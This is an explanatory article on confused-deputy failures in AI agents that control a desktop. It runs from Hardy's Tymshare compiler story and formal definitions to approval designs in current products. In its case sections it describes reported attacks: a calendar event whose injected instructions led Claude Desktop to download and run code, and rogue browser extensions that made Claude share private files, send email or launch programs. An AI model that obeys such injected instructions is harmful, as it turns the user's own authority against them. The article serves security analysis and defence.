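# Confused-deputy failures in AI agents that control a desktop

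## The confused deputy and the desktop agent

A confused deputy is a program that uses authority it holds for one party to serve another. The term comes from computer security, where it first described a compiler and later web browsers and servers. It also fits AI agents that operate a desktop or a code editor. In such an agent, a language model reads the screen, and ordinary software carries out the clicks and keystrokes the model requests. The agent can open nearly everything its user can, and it reads web pages, documents and messages that other people wrote. The checks between the model's request and the desktop determine whether a click serves the user or somebody else.

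Norm Hardy coined the name in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a fault from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" and says he changed inessential details. He also had a stake in its conclusion, because his employer, Key Logic, built an operating system on the design the article recommends. But the story's logic holds up without the historical details, and readers can check it step by step.

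Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's optional debugging output. The staff had also added code that counted which language features people used and wrote the counts to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write files in the directory where it was installed. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

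One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. What followed was this:

1. The user ran the compiler, as users of the system ordinarily did.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and requested to open that file for output. Its code did the same with every name a user supplied.
3. The operating system found that the compiler held the license for SYSX and that the file was in SYSX, so it opened the file.
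4. The compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Every check on this path passed correctly under its own rule. The operating system checked the file's location against the compiler's license. It should have checked the file against the rights of the user who supplied its name, but the compiler's request did not identify where the name came from.

Hardy considers the obvious patches and finds that none works. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and some users had legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse BILL, but BILL was not the only sensitive file, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Limiting the license to the statistics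 file would have protected the billing records but left a smaller version of the same flaw, because a user could still have named STAT.

The output code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when the staff added the license, for a purpose unrelated to debugging output. A reviewer who read either change alone would have found no problem.

To fix this, Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", or state which of its two authorities it was using. A request to open BILL on the user's authority then correctly failed. The fix did not last well because some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had kinds of permission other than file access. By Hardy's last count, the rule for whether a program could open a file had grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors".

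The story illustrates most of the terms used below. A *principal* is a party whose wishes a program may act on, and the compiler had two, the user and the Tymshare staff. A *deputy* is a program that acts for others with authority of its own, as the compiler did. *Authority* is what a principal or program is able and permitted to do. *Designation* is the way a request identifies its object, here by file name. *Ambient authority* is authority that a program uses automatically, without specifying which permission it relies on, as the compiler did when it applied its license to a file name supplied by a user. A *capability*, in access control, is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and carries the right to use it.

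The idea of a capability is older than Hardy's article. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 survey *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" and contrasts it with the access control list, which records the principals who may use each object. Hardy proposed that the user give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, so that the compiler could write only where the user could.

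A compiler can be a confused deputy even when it has only the rights it needs. Lecture slides from UT Austin, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, change the story so that the compiler's job includes updating the billing file, which means the administrator intended it to have write access. The access check passes because the compiler is allowed to write to the file, and the records are still lost. Removing surplus rights reduces the damage a deputy can do, but the deputy can still use its remaining rights for the wrong party.

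### How a desktop agent acts

A desktop agent divides its work between a model and a local program. The model receives a description of the screen and returns a request for an action, which only the local program can carry out.

The model's description of the screen is usually a screenshot, but it can also come from the accessibility tree, the structured list of windows, buttons and text fields that applications publish for screen readers and similar tools. Vellum's *Computer Use*, the documentation for one commercial agent, lists both sources. The tree gives the model named elements to choose from, while with a screenshot the model has to work out which pixels make up a button.

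Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a reference for developers building on its Claude models, describes the loop in detail. The developer's application sends the user's task to the model, which requests one or more actions from a fixed set of 17, including taking a screenshot, clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing and pressing a key combination. The application performs the actions and sends the results back to the model, usually with a new screenshot. The loop ends when the model stops requesting actions or the application reaches its limit on rounds. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same loop in five steps, and Google documents a similar one for its Gemini models.

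In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks for a picture of a cat on the desktop. The model writes that it will open the web browser, then requests a left click at the point 512, 742, followed by a screenshot. The click request contains only a button and two coordinates, and the browser is mentioned only in the accompanying text.

Those numbers are pixel positions in the screenshot, which is often smaller than the screen. *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, Anthropic's guide to screen control in its command-line coding agent Claude Code, gives the example of a 16-inch MacBook Pro, where a capture of 3456 by 2234 pixels shrinks to roughly 1372 by 887 before the model receives it. The local program has to scale the model's coordinates back up by the same factor, about two and a half. It then generates the kind of input event a mouse would produce. OpenAI's integration guide includes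 handlers that do this translation for a Linux desktop.

Typing is even less tied to a specific target. In Anthropic's tool, the typing action takes only the text as input and enters it "at the current keyboard focus", meaning the window, and the field within it, that currently receives keyboard input. The model can also return several actions at once. In Anthropic's example, a batch contains a click near the top of the screen, a search phrase to type, and a screenshot. The phrase goes into whatever the click brought into focus. The model receives no new screenshot between the click and the typing, so it chooses the text before it can check where the text will go.

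### Three layers of permission

On a Mac, an agent's click may require up to three decisions before it reaches an application: one about the agent's program, one about the application, and one about the click.

The operating system decides access by program. macOS requires the Accessibility permission before a program can click and type in other applications, and Screen Recording before it can capture what they display. The user turns on each permission for each program in the system settings. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* warns that a program with this access can also get to contacts, calendar and other information. Apple's *Control access to screen and system audio recording on Mac* describes the same per-program switch for recording. Both settings identify which programs have access, but not which applications those programs may use it on.

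The permission can also cover more than a user expects. Anthropic advises people who run Claude Code in a terminal window and have trouble with the recording permission to look for the terminal app in the list of programs. The permission therefore belongs to the terminal, which people use to run many other programs. Windows may lack this permission layer altogether. *Desktop application*, Anthropic's manual for its desktop coding app, describes a Windows setup that is complete once the user switches on one setting inside the app.

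The agent's own software decides whether the agent may use a particular application. The code that decides whether an agent's proposed action may run is the *gate*, and a person's recorded consent to an action or a class of actions is an *approval*. When the agent first needs an application, the gate shows a prompt, and the user allows or refuses access. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the guide to screen control in the company's coding agent Codex, states that these approvals are separate from the macOS permissions. Vendors differ on how long an approval lasts and how much control it gives. Every vendor's code has to enforce the approval itself, because macOS has already allowed the agent's program to operate applications in general.

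Consent to individual actions varies more between vendors than any other layer. Vellum prompts the user for every action. OpenAI says only that Codex "may also ask" before sensitive or disruptive ones. In Google's loop, if the user declines to confirm an action, the application can tell the model or end the session. Anthropic advises developers who want a person to confirm consequential steps to check before each action in a batch, because one batch can complete a multistep operation before the model's next turn.

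Some of what looks like this layer is behavior the model learned in training. According to *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, an Anthropic help page for its office-work agent, Claude is trained to avoid risky operations such as transferring funds or deleting files, but may occasionally act outside these limits. Such training probably prevents many bad actions, but it is not a gate, because no code compares the proposed action with anything the user agreed to.

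Suppose an agent is about to click "Send" in a mail program. The macOS permission lets the agent's program click, and the app approval lets it click in the mail program. Only consent to the single action covers this message and this recipient, and many configurations don't ask for that consent for an ordinary email.

### Why the agent holds most of the user's authority

Mainstream desktop systems attach most rights to accounts. A program runs under the account of the person who starts it, and when it opens a file, the system checks the file's permissions against that account, regardless of the program's purpose. Hardy noticed this half of the problem too, writing that the user "yields his authority" to the compiler merely by running it, which also makes Trojan horses possible.

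Published notes on Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro's *The Structure of Authority* (2005) attribute the pattern to how systems handle designation, rather than to careless programmers. On this view, nobody can know how much authority a program needs until the user picks a file or makes some other request. A system that sets permissions separately and in advance lacks that information, so it favors convenience and gives every application the user's full access to files, email and the network.

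Desktop systems have added protections such as the Accessibility and Screen Recording switches. In *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop* (2025), the software engineer Sophie Alpert observes that these protections do little against an agent, because a useful agent needs most of them turned off. She writes that separate user accounts would create a real boundary, but that in practice people do all their work under one. She wants to give an agent access to everything except her password manager, her bank and a few credential files, and finds no good way to specify that.

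A desktop agent still has most of the user's authority, but not all of it. OpenAI states that Codex cannot authenticate as an administrator or approve security and privacy prompts. Commands that a coding agent runs in a terminal can also be confined to a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses they can reach. Screen control usually isn't sandboxed, and Anthropic tells users of Cowork that there is no sandbox between Claude and their applications. Developers can instead isolate the entire desktop, as Anthropic's reference implementation does by running a complete Linux desktop inside a container. An agent in that container has little of the user's authority unless someone signs in to an account or mounts a personal folder there. However, it cannot work with the applications already open on the user's own machine, which is often the reason for wanting such an agent.

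On that machine, the agent's authority extends well beyond local files. Browsers and mail programs keep people signed in, and OpenAI cautions that websites may treat an agent's clicks and form submissions as coming from the user's account. Applications can also open one another. In Anthropic's example, a link in an approved mail program opens in Chrome, which the user never approved. Anthropic can keep the Chrome window out of the model's view, but it cannot stop the link from opening. The agent can open the link with a click because the mail program has its own standing permission to open links.

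### A screen position in place of a file name

The agent's local program is in the same position as Tymshare's compiler. It has broad authority, partly from the operating system's grants and partly from the user's account, and it acts on targets that something else designates. Where Hardy's user supplied a file name, the model supplies a screen position, or text for whichever window is in front. The desktop delivers the click to whatever is at that position, and the application responds as if the user had clicked.

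A screen position identifies its target less reliably than a file name did. The name BILL referred to the same file each time anyone used it, and a check could have recognized it. The point 512, 742 refers to whatever is there when the click arrives, which may differ from what was there when the local program took the screenshot. A command to type text does not include even a position. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visual Confused Deputy* that a rule that inspects only the click command cannot tell a harmless click from a dangerous one, because the command has no meaning without the screenshot.

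Liu and colleagues define a visual confused deputy event as one in which the model selects one element to click but its coordinates land on another. They list three causes: the model gets a button's position wrong, someone alters the screenshot, or the screen changes before the click. The error rates they cite for the first cause come from older models, and better models should reduce them. Greater accuracy would not help when the screen changes after the screenshot is taken. The desktop cannot catch the mistake either, because, as *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) puts it, "a misaligned click is still a valid system action".

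Liu and colleagues describe their definition as a generalization of Hardy's, but the two are less closely related than that. Tymshare's compiler wrote to exactly the file whose name it had received, and its only mistake was about whose authority applied to that file. A desktop agent can fail in the same way while clicking exactly where it intends. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes follows instructions it finds on a web page or in an image even when they conflict with the user's. If a page's author gets the agent to press a button that only the user has the right to press, the agent hits its intended target, but the page's author chose that target. The input event gives the receiving application a position and a mouse button, but doesn't identify which principal wanted the click.

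## When one party's request uses another party's authority

A confused-deputy failure requires a requester, the principal whose request led to the action, who lacks the right to perform it, and a deputy that has the right and exercises it because of the request. If the user wanted a click, the agent that made it has done its job. Two papers from 2026 define this condition in symbols but differ on who can be a requester. Under one of the definitions, a desktop agent would almost never qualify as a confused deputy.

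Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives the more general version. It writes a right as a pair (o, r), where o is an operation, such as writing, and r is a resource, such as a file. Priv(U) is the set of all the pairs that a principal U holds, the sign ∈ means "is in", and ∉ means "is not in". A confused deputy occurs when a user U, a deputy D and a right (o, r) meet four conditions:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U). The requester lacks the right.
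2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D). The deputy has it.
3. U sends a request to D.
4. As a consequence of that request, D executes (o, r).

All four conditions hold in Hardy's story, where o is writing and r is the billing file. The fourth condition rules out coincidence. If a bug in the compiler had made it overwrite the billing file every midnight, the first three conditions would hold for any user who had run it that day, but no user's request would have caused the damage.

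*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from a graph of permissions. Each node is a "source", which can be a user, file, database, web page, tool or the agent itself. R is the set of permitted connections, so (s₁, s₂) ∈ R means s₁ may access or influence s₂. S_auth is the set of sources the system has authenticated at the current step, such as a signed-in user. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee doesn't have permission to access the personnel database, but the agent does, and it runs the query.

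| Part of the definition | Gallo | Siu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | U, any principal | s_user, who must be in S_auth |
| Deputy | D | s_agent |
| Requester lacks the right | (o, r) ∉ Priv(U) | (s_user, s_target) ∉ R |
| Deputy has the right | (o, r) ∈ Priv(D) | (s_agent, s_target) ∈ R |
| Link between them | D executes (o, r) as a consequence of U's request | the agent accesses s_target in a task that the user started |

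A connection in R does not specify an operation. Someone who may read a shared calendar but not edit it still has a connection to the calendar, so an agent that edited it for them would not meet Siu and colleagues' condition for a confused deputy. Gallo's pairs distinguish reading from editing. Desktop agents need that kind of distinction because people read and send messages in the same mail window.

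The larger difference is in the requester's rights. An employee using a company system can easily have fewer rights than the company's agent. On a personal computer, the agent gets its authority from the signed-in user, so it can seldom do anything the user cannot. The parties who lack rights on that machine are the people who write web pages, send messages or make browser extensions, none of whom has signed in. Siu and colleagues cover these parties under prompt injection instead. Gallo's principal can be anything with its own permissions, including a person, a service account or a program, which suits the desktop better.

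Siu and colleagues' classification of the salary query is also questionable. They say it violates source authorization, which requires instructions to come from authenticated sources. But their formula for this requirement only tests whether the source is in S_auth, and the employee is. Another of their requirements, data isolation, compares the origin of a query's text with the permissions on its destination. It would catch the query if the software traced the text to the employee, but miss it if the software treated the text as the agent's own.

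### Deputies that are supposed to exceed their requesters

The four conditions seem far too broad. People use deputies to do things they can't do themselves. A payment service moves money through banking systems that the shopper cannot access, and a program for changing passwords writes to a file that ordinary users cannot edit. Both meet all four conditions on a literal reading, but neither is a confused deputy.

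Gallo answers by widening what counts as the requester's authority. The "origin authority context", C₀, is the set of rights a requester brings to a particular request. It includes everything the requester is entitled to cause, even indirectly. A shopper has no right to operate the bank's systems but is entitled to cause a payment, so the payment is in C₀. A deputy is confused when it applies its own authority to a target the request designates, for an action the requester was not entitled to cause. In symbols, (o, r) ∉ C₀, yet (o, r) executes because of the request. Gallo calls such a deputy an "open passthrough".

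The refinement also allows a deputy to do work that the user didn't request. Tymshare's compiler added its usage counts to the statistics file on the staff's behalf, so the user's rights didn't matter. When it wrote debugging output to a file in the user's own directory, it did something the user was entitled to have it do. Only the write to the billing file used the staff's authority on a file that the user had chosen but had no right to write to.

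The two cases differ in whether the delegation was intended. Banks and merchants set up payment services so that shoppers could cause payments. Nobody at Tymshare decided that users should be able to overwrite company files, but the compiler's license gave them that power.

This answers the objection well, but it requires somebody to decide in advance what each requester may cause, and the software needs a record of that decision. For a payment service, contracts and code supply the record. A desktop agent usually gets a sentence in English. In Gallo's example, a user asks an agent to summarize a document d, so C₀ contains only (summarize, d). If hidden text in the document tells the agent to delete files, the model rules out the deletion because it falls outside C₀. The example works because "summarize" has a narrow meaning. A request to tidy a folder authorizes some deletions and not others,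 and Gallo's model doesn't determine which, because it starts from a C₀ that somebody has already worked out.

Siu and colleagues face the same difficulty but use different terms. Their function H_p takes the user's prompt and returns the objective, o₀. A second function, H_a, takes a proposed action, the record of the task so far and o₀, and returns 1 if the action serves the objective and 0 if it doesn't. They present both as ideal specifications that real systems can only approximate, for example by having another language model judge the action. The formal definitions determine what counts as a confused deputy once we know what the requester is entitled to, but for many everyday requests, working that out is most of the problem.

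### What an ordinary permission check leaves out

A user of Tymshare's compiler could also have named the statistics file as the destination for debugging output. The compiler would then have written to the same file it updated on every run. The program, operation and file would have been the same in both cases, but only the staff's update was legitimate.

Gallo turns this kind of example into a general result. An event is written e = (o, r, ℓ), where ℓ is the lineage, the chain of steps that led to the event. Most permission checks ignore the lineage and test only whether the acting program holds the right. Let p be the function that discards the lineage, so that p(o, r, ℓ) = (o, r), and let A be the check's verdict on an event. A check that ignores lineage computes its verdict from the pair (o, r) alone, so A(e) = Ā(p(e)) for some rule Ā.

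If two events, e and e′, have the same operation and resource but different lineages, discarding the lineage leaves the same pair, so p(e) = p(e′) and A(e) = A(e′). The check must then permit both or refuse both. It can permit the statistics update and refuse the debugging output only if it uses some information about where the request came from.

The proof's conclusion is close to its assumption, but the proof covers every rule of this form, so adding more conditions about the file or the program will not distinguish the two writes. Tymshare's system call for switching hats did distinguish them.

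Gallo also shows that no system can be safe from confused deputies if its checks ignore lineage and its deputies hold their own authority alongside the requester's. A designer could remove the deputy's own authority, but then a compiler could not keep usage statistics and a payment service could not hold its banking credentials. Gallo considers that impractical and concludes that checks must take lineage into account. This is hard for desktop agents, because a click reaches the application without any lineage.

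### Related failures

**Prompt injection** is a technique that can produce a confused deputy. An attacker places instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent treats them as commands. Siu and colleagues define the indirect form, where the text comes from an outside source, by two conditions: a source whose text acted as an instruction is not in S_auth, and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective (H_a = 0). The second condition excludes outside instructions that serve the user's objective, such as "Bake at 350°F" on an unauthenticated web page when the user has asked for help with that recipe.

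Confused-deputy failures and prompt injection can each happen without the other. Tymshare's compiler was a confused deputy but read no prompts, and the employee who asked for salaries injected nothing. An injected prompt on a web page might get an agent to repeat a false claim in its summary. The agent need not have used any right that the page's author lacked, since the author could already show false claims to anyone who visited the page.

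*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) treats prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content gets the agent to act with the human user's authority. The paper separates a record of who delegated authority to whom from a record of where content came from. An email inbox belongs in both, because the user lets the agent read it and strangers can send messages to it. The classification fits injections that end in an action on the user's behalf, which are the dangerous ones on a desktop, better than injections that only produce a misleading summary.

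One of Siu and colleagues' examples fits none of their own categories. A shopping agent follows an instruction on a recipe page about which of the user's payment cards to use. They call this a violation, since only the user should choose the card. Yet buying the ingredients with that card serves the shopping task, so H_a = 1 and the case is not prompt injection by their definition. Their combined formula for a secure action also allows an unauthenticated source whenever H_a = 1. The case is not a confused deputy in their sense either, because the signed-in user has the right to use the card. It does meet Gallo's conditions, with the page's author as the requester. The author had no right to choose the card, but the agent could choose it and did so because of the author's text.

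**Privilege escalation** is the broader term for any way a party gains authority that nobody meant it to have, including through stolen passwords and memory errors in an operating system. Many of these involve no deputy. In a confused-deputy failure, the program that acts holds its authority legitimately and may be working exactly as written.

Another possible cause is a **check-to-use race**, in which a condition changes between the time it is checked and the time it is acted on. If another party times the change so that an agent's click lands on a button that party chose, the result can be a confused deputy. If a notification happens to slide under the pointer, the resulting click is only an accident, because nobody requested it. Tymshare's loss involved no race. The billing file was the same file when the operating system checked it and when the compiler wrote to it, so a faster check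 would not have prevented the loss.

An agent with too much authority can do damage even when only one principal is involved. In another of Siu and colleagues' examples, a cooking assistant that is supposed to buy ingredients also adds a skillet to the cart because the recipe recommends a particular pan. They classify this as task drift because no outside source ordered the purchase. A spending limit or a better model would help.

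A practical way to tell these apart is to ask whether certainty about who was behind the request would have changed the correct decision at the gate. It would have in the card example, but not in the skillet example, because the user was the only person making requests there.

### A calendar entry that runs code

Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for using Claude on a personal computer, supports extensions, which are local programs that give the model additional tools. They are built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. In February 2026, the browser security company LayerX published *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, which describes what happened when researchers gave Claude both access to Google Calendar and an extension that could run commands.

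In LayerX's test, the user told Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it". One event contained plain instructions to download some code and run it. Claude read the event and passed the instructions to the extension, and the code ran without a confirmation prompt. LayerX found no fixed safeguard to stop calendar text, which outsiders can write, from becoming input for a tool that runs commands.

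The requester is whoever wrote the calendar event, and the deputy is Claude Desktop together with its extension. The deputy has the right to run code on the user's computer, but it lacks the information that the instruction to do so came from the calendar and not from the user.

Anthropic decided not to fix the flaw, telling the researchers that it "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. It reasoned that users choose which extensions to run and grant their permissions. A spokesperson added that the attack requires the user to have intentionally installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts.

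The absence of a prompt, which LayerX presents as part of the flaw, depended on a permission the user had granted earlier. The maximum severity score of 10 came from LayerX's own researcher. LayerX's count of more than 10,000 affected users does not show how many had both a command-running extension and permission for it to run unprompted.

But Anthropic's reply mostly concerns whether the deputy had the right to run commands, which nobody disputes. A user who lets an extension run commands without prompts has not agreed to let anyone who can add a calendar event choose those commands. Whether the user agreed to that depends more on the wording of the request than on the installation. "Take care of it" does allow the calendar's contents to determine some of what the agent does, much as "follow this recipe" does with a web page. If the phrase covers only scheduling, running code was outside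 C₀ and this is a confused-deputy failure. If it covers anything an event might contain, the user delegated carelessly and the agent did what the user asked. The scheduling interpretation is far more plausible. However, to refuse the command, a gate would have needed some record that the request covered only scheduling, and a standing permission to run the extension provided none.

### Messages in the user's name

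The calendar case depends on how to interpret a vague request. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, had a flaw that is much less debatable. The extension lets Claude read web pages and act on them, and it accepts messages from scripts on claude.ai. The browser identifies these messages by their *origin*, essentially the address of the site whose page sent them. But other installed extensions can run scripts inside the same page, and their messages have the same origin.

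LayerX reported in May 2026 that an extension with no special permissions could give Claude instructions. The check on these messages compared the message's origin with a permitted address, when it should have established which program had sent the message. In LayerX's demonstrations, Claude shared a restricted Google Drive file with an outsider, sent an email and took source code from a private GitHub repository.

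The other extension is the requester, and Claude's extension is the deputy. The right is the user's signed-in access to mail, files and code, which the other extension could not reach by itself. The missing fact is who sent the request. LayerX calls this a "confused deputy", and the definition fits under any reading of the user's intentions, since none would put an unrelated extension in charge of the user's mail.

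Anthropic replied to the report within a day, saying that an earlier report already covered the issue and that a coming release would remove the code that accepted the messages. According to LayerX, the version released on 6 May kept that code and added approval prompts for sensitive actions. The researchers could still get instructions through under some conditions. They argued that the prompts did not address the original mistake of trusting the page without identifying the program.

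Techlicious' *A Claude for Chrome flaw lets rogue extensions read your Gmail* describes two related flaws that researchers at Manifold Security found later, both still present in the version of 7 July. In one, Claude's extension responded to a click on a particular button without checking that a person had clicked it, so a script could supply the click. The extension treated the simulated click as the user's request, just as it had treated a message from the right page. Anthropic closed both reports, saying that an internal report already covered the click flaw and that nothing outside its own systems could reach the other. Independent researchers dispute the second claim.

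The same kind of mistake can extend from the browser to the whole computer. Dispatch was a feature for sending tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape*, published by the endpoint security company Forever Security in November 2026, describes how Dispatch also accepted instructions from an ordinary signed-in session on the Claude website. A browser extension that could run scripts on that site could therefore send tasks to the desktop as if the user had sent them.

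In Weizman's test, a script that controlled a web page got Claude to install a software package, which then opened the Calculator app as a harmless stand-in for a more damaging action. Claude Desktop asked for approval, but the prompts appeared in that same page, so they didn't ensure that a person made the decision.

Dispatch matched the session to the user's account when it should have established that the user had authorized the command. Weizman's central point is that a signed-in session doesn't prove such authorization. The requester is the browser extension, the deputy is Claude Desktop, and the right is to run programs on the computer. The extension gained more than in the Chrome case because its permission to alter one website let it control software outside the browser.

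The researchers demonstrated the attack on a single computer. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), they also described an attack from one machine to another under the same Claude account but did not demonstrate it, and they reported no real-world attacks. The researchers say Anthropic accepted their report as valid in May but closed it as a duplicate of an issue it had found internally, then told them in October that it would retire Dispatch.

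Retiring Dispatch was a blunt and slow fix. According to the researchers, Anthropic had given them the end of October as its target. TuttoTech's *Anthropic dice addio a Dispatch* (2026) reported in early December that the shutdown would start on 7 December, with the date varying between accounts. Anthropic is directing many subscribers to a feature called Projects, which can also start tasks on the user's computer. Weizman claims that two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Cowork sessions, allow the same attack, but he reports no test of either. It is therefore unclear whether retiring Dispatch will eliminate the mistake.

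The Chrome and Dispatch cases are both impersonation and confused-deputy failures. In each, somebody posed as the user, and the deputy was serving the user as far as it could tell. The cases still meet Gallo's conditions, which depend on who actually sent the request, not on who the deputy believed had sent it.

The impersonation exposes a limit of the formal models, which can fail if the system starts with the wrong principal, even if it tracks lineage perfectly from the second step onward. Gallo's paper treats authentication as a separate matter and assumes that an attacker has not compromised the step that first establishes authority. Once Dispatch accepts the extension's message as the user's, C₀ contains the user's rights and every later step stays within them, so the model would not detect a violation. Siu and colleagues' model would catch the attack only if its function for tracing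 sources returned the extension, but Dispatch could not determine that the message came from there.

### Screen control that belongs to a terminal

A permission can also go to the wrong program before any request arrives. On a Mac, the screen permissions that Claude Code uses can belong to the terminal app it runs in. A user who turns on Accessibility for the terminal may intend only to let Claude Code click and type. But if macOS applies the terminal app's permissions to everything started in it, a script from a downloaded project run there can click and type too.

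The evidence for this is weaker than for the other cases. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice and Apple's per-program switches are consistent with other programs in the terminal sharing that access, but they do not prove it, so the risk is a reasonable inference rather than a demonstrated attack.

If the inference is correct, the authority used is permission to control other applications, and the missing fact is which program inside the terminal the user meant to authorize. The script would be the requester. The deputy is harder to identify because the terminal doesn't click anything for the script. The script sends macOS a request to deliver a click, and macOS permits it because of the terminal's entry in the settings.

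It is more accurate to say that the user gave the terminal too much authority, and that the script used the excess itself, than to call macOS the deputy. macOS does have authority over every window and acts on programs' requests, but if that were enough, every overly broad permission would make the operating system a confused deputy, and the term would no longer be useful. The check identified the wrong actor here, whereas in the calendar, Chrome and Dispatch cases it identified the right actor but did not account for the party behind the request.

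This would become a confused-deputy failure if the script got Claude Code to do the clicking, for instance by writing instructions into a file that the agent reads. Claude Code would then use its screen control on behalf of the script's author. Running the agent in a separate terminal app, used for nothing else, would probably keep the script from clicking on its own, but it would not stop the agent from following the script's instructions.

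## What an approval records and what it leaves out

When a user clicks "Allow", the gate usually stores the answer and reuses it, so one decision can cover many later actions. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of shortcut in their 1975 survey. One of their eight design principles, *complete mediation*, is that "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They conclude that a system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They also want designers to be skeptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because if someone's authority changes, the system must update the stored results.

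A computer can repeat most authority checks quickly, but an approval records a person's judgment, and users cannot reasonably be asked for a new one at every click. Any product that lets one approval cover several actions therefore needs a rule for which actions it covers. The *approval key* is the set of facts the gate compares when it applies that rule. If the key contains only the app's name, a user who lets an agent add an appointment to a calendar has also let it delete every other appointment.

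### Five fields

Suppose a user lets an agent email a landlord about a leaking tap. The approval could record five facts. The *requester* is the user, and the *action* is sending. The *object* is a message to the landlord in the user's mail program, and the *content* is the message's text. The *lifetime* is how long the approval lasts, which might be for this one message, for the rest of the afternoon or forever.

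Each field in a recorded approval can be broad or narrow. The object might be the whole mail program, one of its windows or a single recipient. Anything the approval doesn't record can change without the agent asking the person again. If a person approves one email and the record includes only the app and the action, the agent could send a different text to a different recipient a week later, at the request of a stranger whose email it had read.

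Suppose three principals can cause an agent to act: the user, the author of a web page the agent reads, and a browser extension. The agent can perform five tasks (read, search, add, edit and delete) in each of four apps (mail, calendar, notes and a spreadsheet), which makes 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 combinations of principal, app and task. The user approves one of these combinations, adding a calendar entry at the user's own request.

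| Facts in the key | Combinations the approval admits |
|---|---|
| App | 3 requesters × 5 tasks = 15 |
| App and requester | 5 tasks = 5 |
| App, requester and task | 1 |

If the key contains only the app, the approval allows 14 combinations that the user never considered, ten of which start with someone other than the user. Adding the requester to the key removes those ten, but the agent can still delete the calendar's contents. Adding the action as well leaves only the approved combination. Even then, the agent could add the wrong appointment, because the key doesn't include the appointment's details.

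The counts measure how loosely a key matches, not how dangerous the unintended permissions are. For example, permission to search a calendar is much less dangerous than permission to erase it.

### What current products store

Vendors' approvals differ most in what they cover and how long they last. OpenWork, an agent for the Mac, has one of the narrower designs. Its *Work in desktop apps* describes an approval window that names the app and the requested task. The user then chooses one window of that app and one of three levels of control. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* covers the company's browser extension, where approvals apply to websites. The entry for Codex below is based on OpenAI's guide as of May 2026.

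| Approval | Object | Action | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, app | One app | Level of control set by the type of app | The session, or 30 minutes if Dispatch started it |
| Claude Code, "Always allow" in its built-in browser | One site | Most actions on the site | Until the user revokes it |
| Claude in Chrome, "Allow this action" | One site | One action | That action |
| Claude in Chrome, "Always allow actions on this site" | One site | All but a few protected actions | Until the user revokes it |
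| Codex, "Always allow" | One app | Using the app | Until the user removes it |
| OpenWork | One window | Reading, app controls, or mouse and keyboard | The session, up to 15 minutes |

Claude Code's built-in browser treats each subdomain as a separate site, so approving a company's public pages doesn't approve its payroll pages on another subdomain. Claude Code's app approvals are coarser. Except for browsers, trading platforms, terminals and code editors, which have special rules, approving an app gives Claude full control of it, meaning Claude can click, type, drag and use keyboard shortcuts. The user can't let Claude read a calendar without also letting it change the calendar. OpenWork offers that choice, but warns that an agent with access to an app may still save files or send messages there.

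The same kind of approval can also cover very different authority. Claude Code's browser uses a clean profile with none of the user's saved logins, while the Chrome extension shares the logins in the user's own browser. Letting Claude act on a bank's website gives it little authority in the clean profile but can give it access to the user's account through the extension, and neither approval records whether the user is signed in.

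An approval can last anywhere from a single action to forever. In Claude Code, an app approved for one task stays available for later tasks in the same session. In sessions started through Dispatch, the phone feature that Anthropic is retiring, the user has to approve the app again after 30 minutes. Codex's "Always allow" extends to future tasks that the user hasn't thought of yet, and OpenAI advises people to choose it only for apps they trust Codex to use automatically. A time limit reduces the chance that something important changes while the approval is valid, but it doesn't narrow what the approval permits during that time.

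None of these approvals records who made the request. Claude Code comes closest to having this information when one session sends a message to another. According to Anthropic, the software labels each message with the session that sent it, and users can set a session to refuse such messages. If Claude acts on a message, however, it uses the receiving session's permission settings and the approvals the user gave that session, even though the software has identified another agent as the source of the request.

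In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user sees the exact lines that Claude proposes to change in a file and accepts or rejects each change. App approvals for screen control include no such review of content. Once the user has approved a mail program, the record contains nothing about what the agent may type into it.

A prompt can also show facts that the key leaves out. OpenWork's window names the task, such as the manual's example of reviewing a document and suggesting clearer wording. But OpenWork lists only a change of app or level of control as a reason to ask again. If that list is complete, a user who let the agent type to fix some wording would not be asked again before it rewrote the document. Claude Code's command-line version can ask for access to several apps at once, along with extras such as the clipboard, which may hold text copied from programs the user has not approved.

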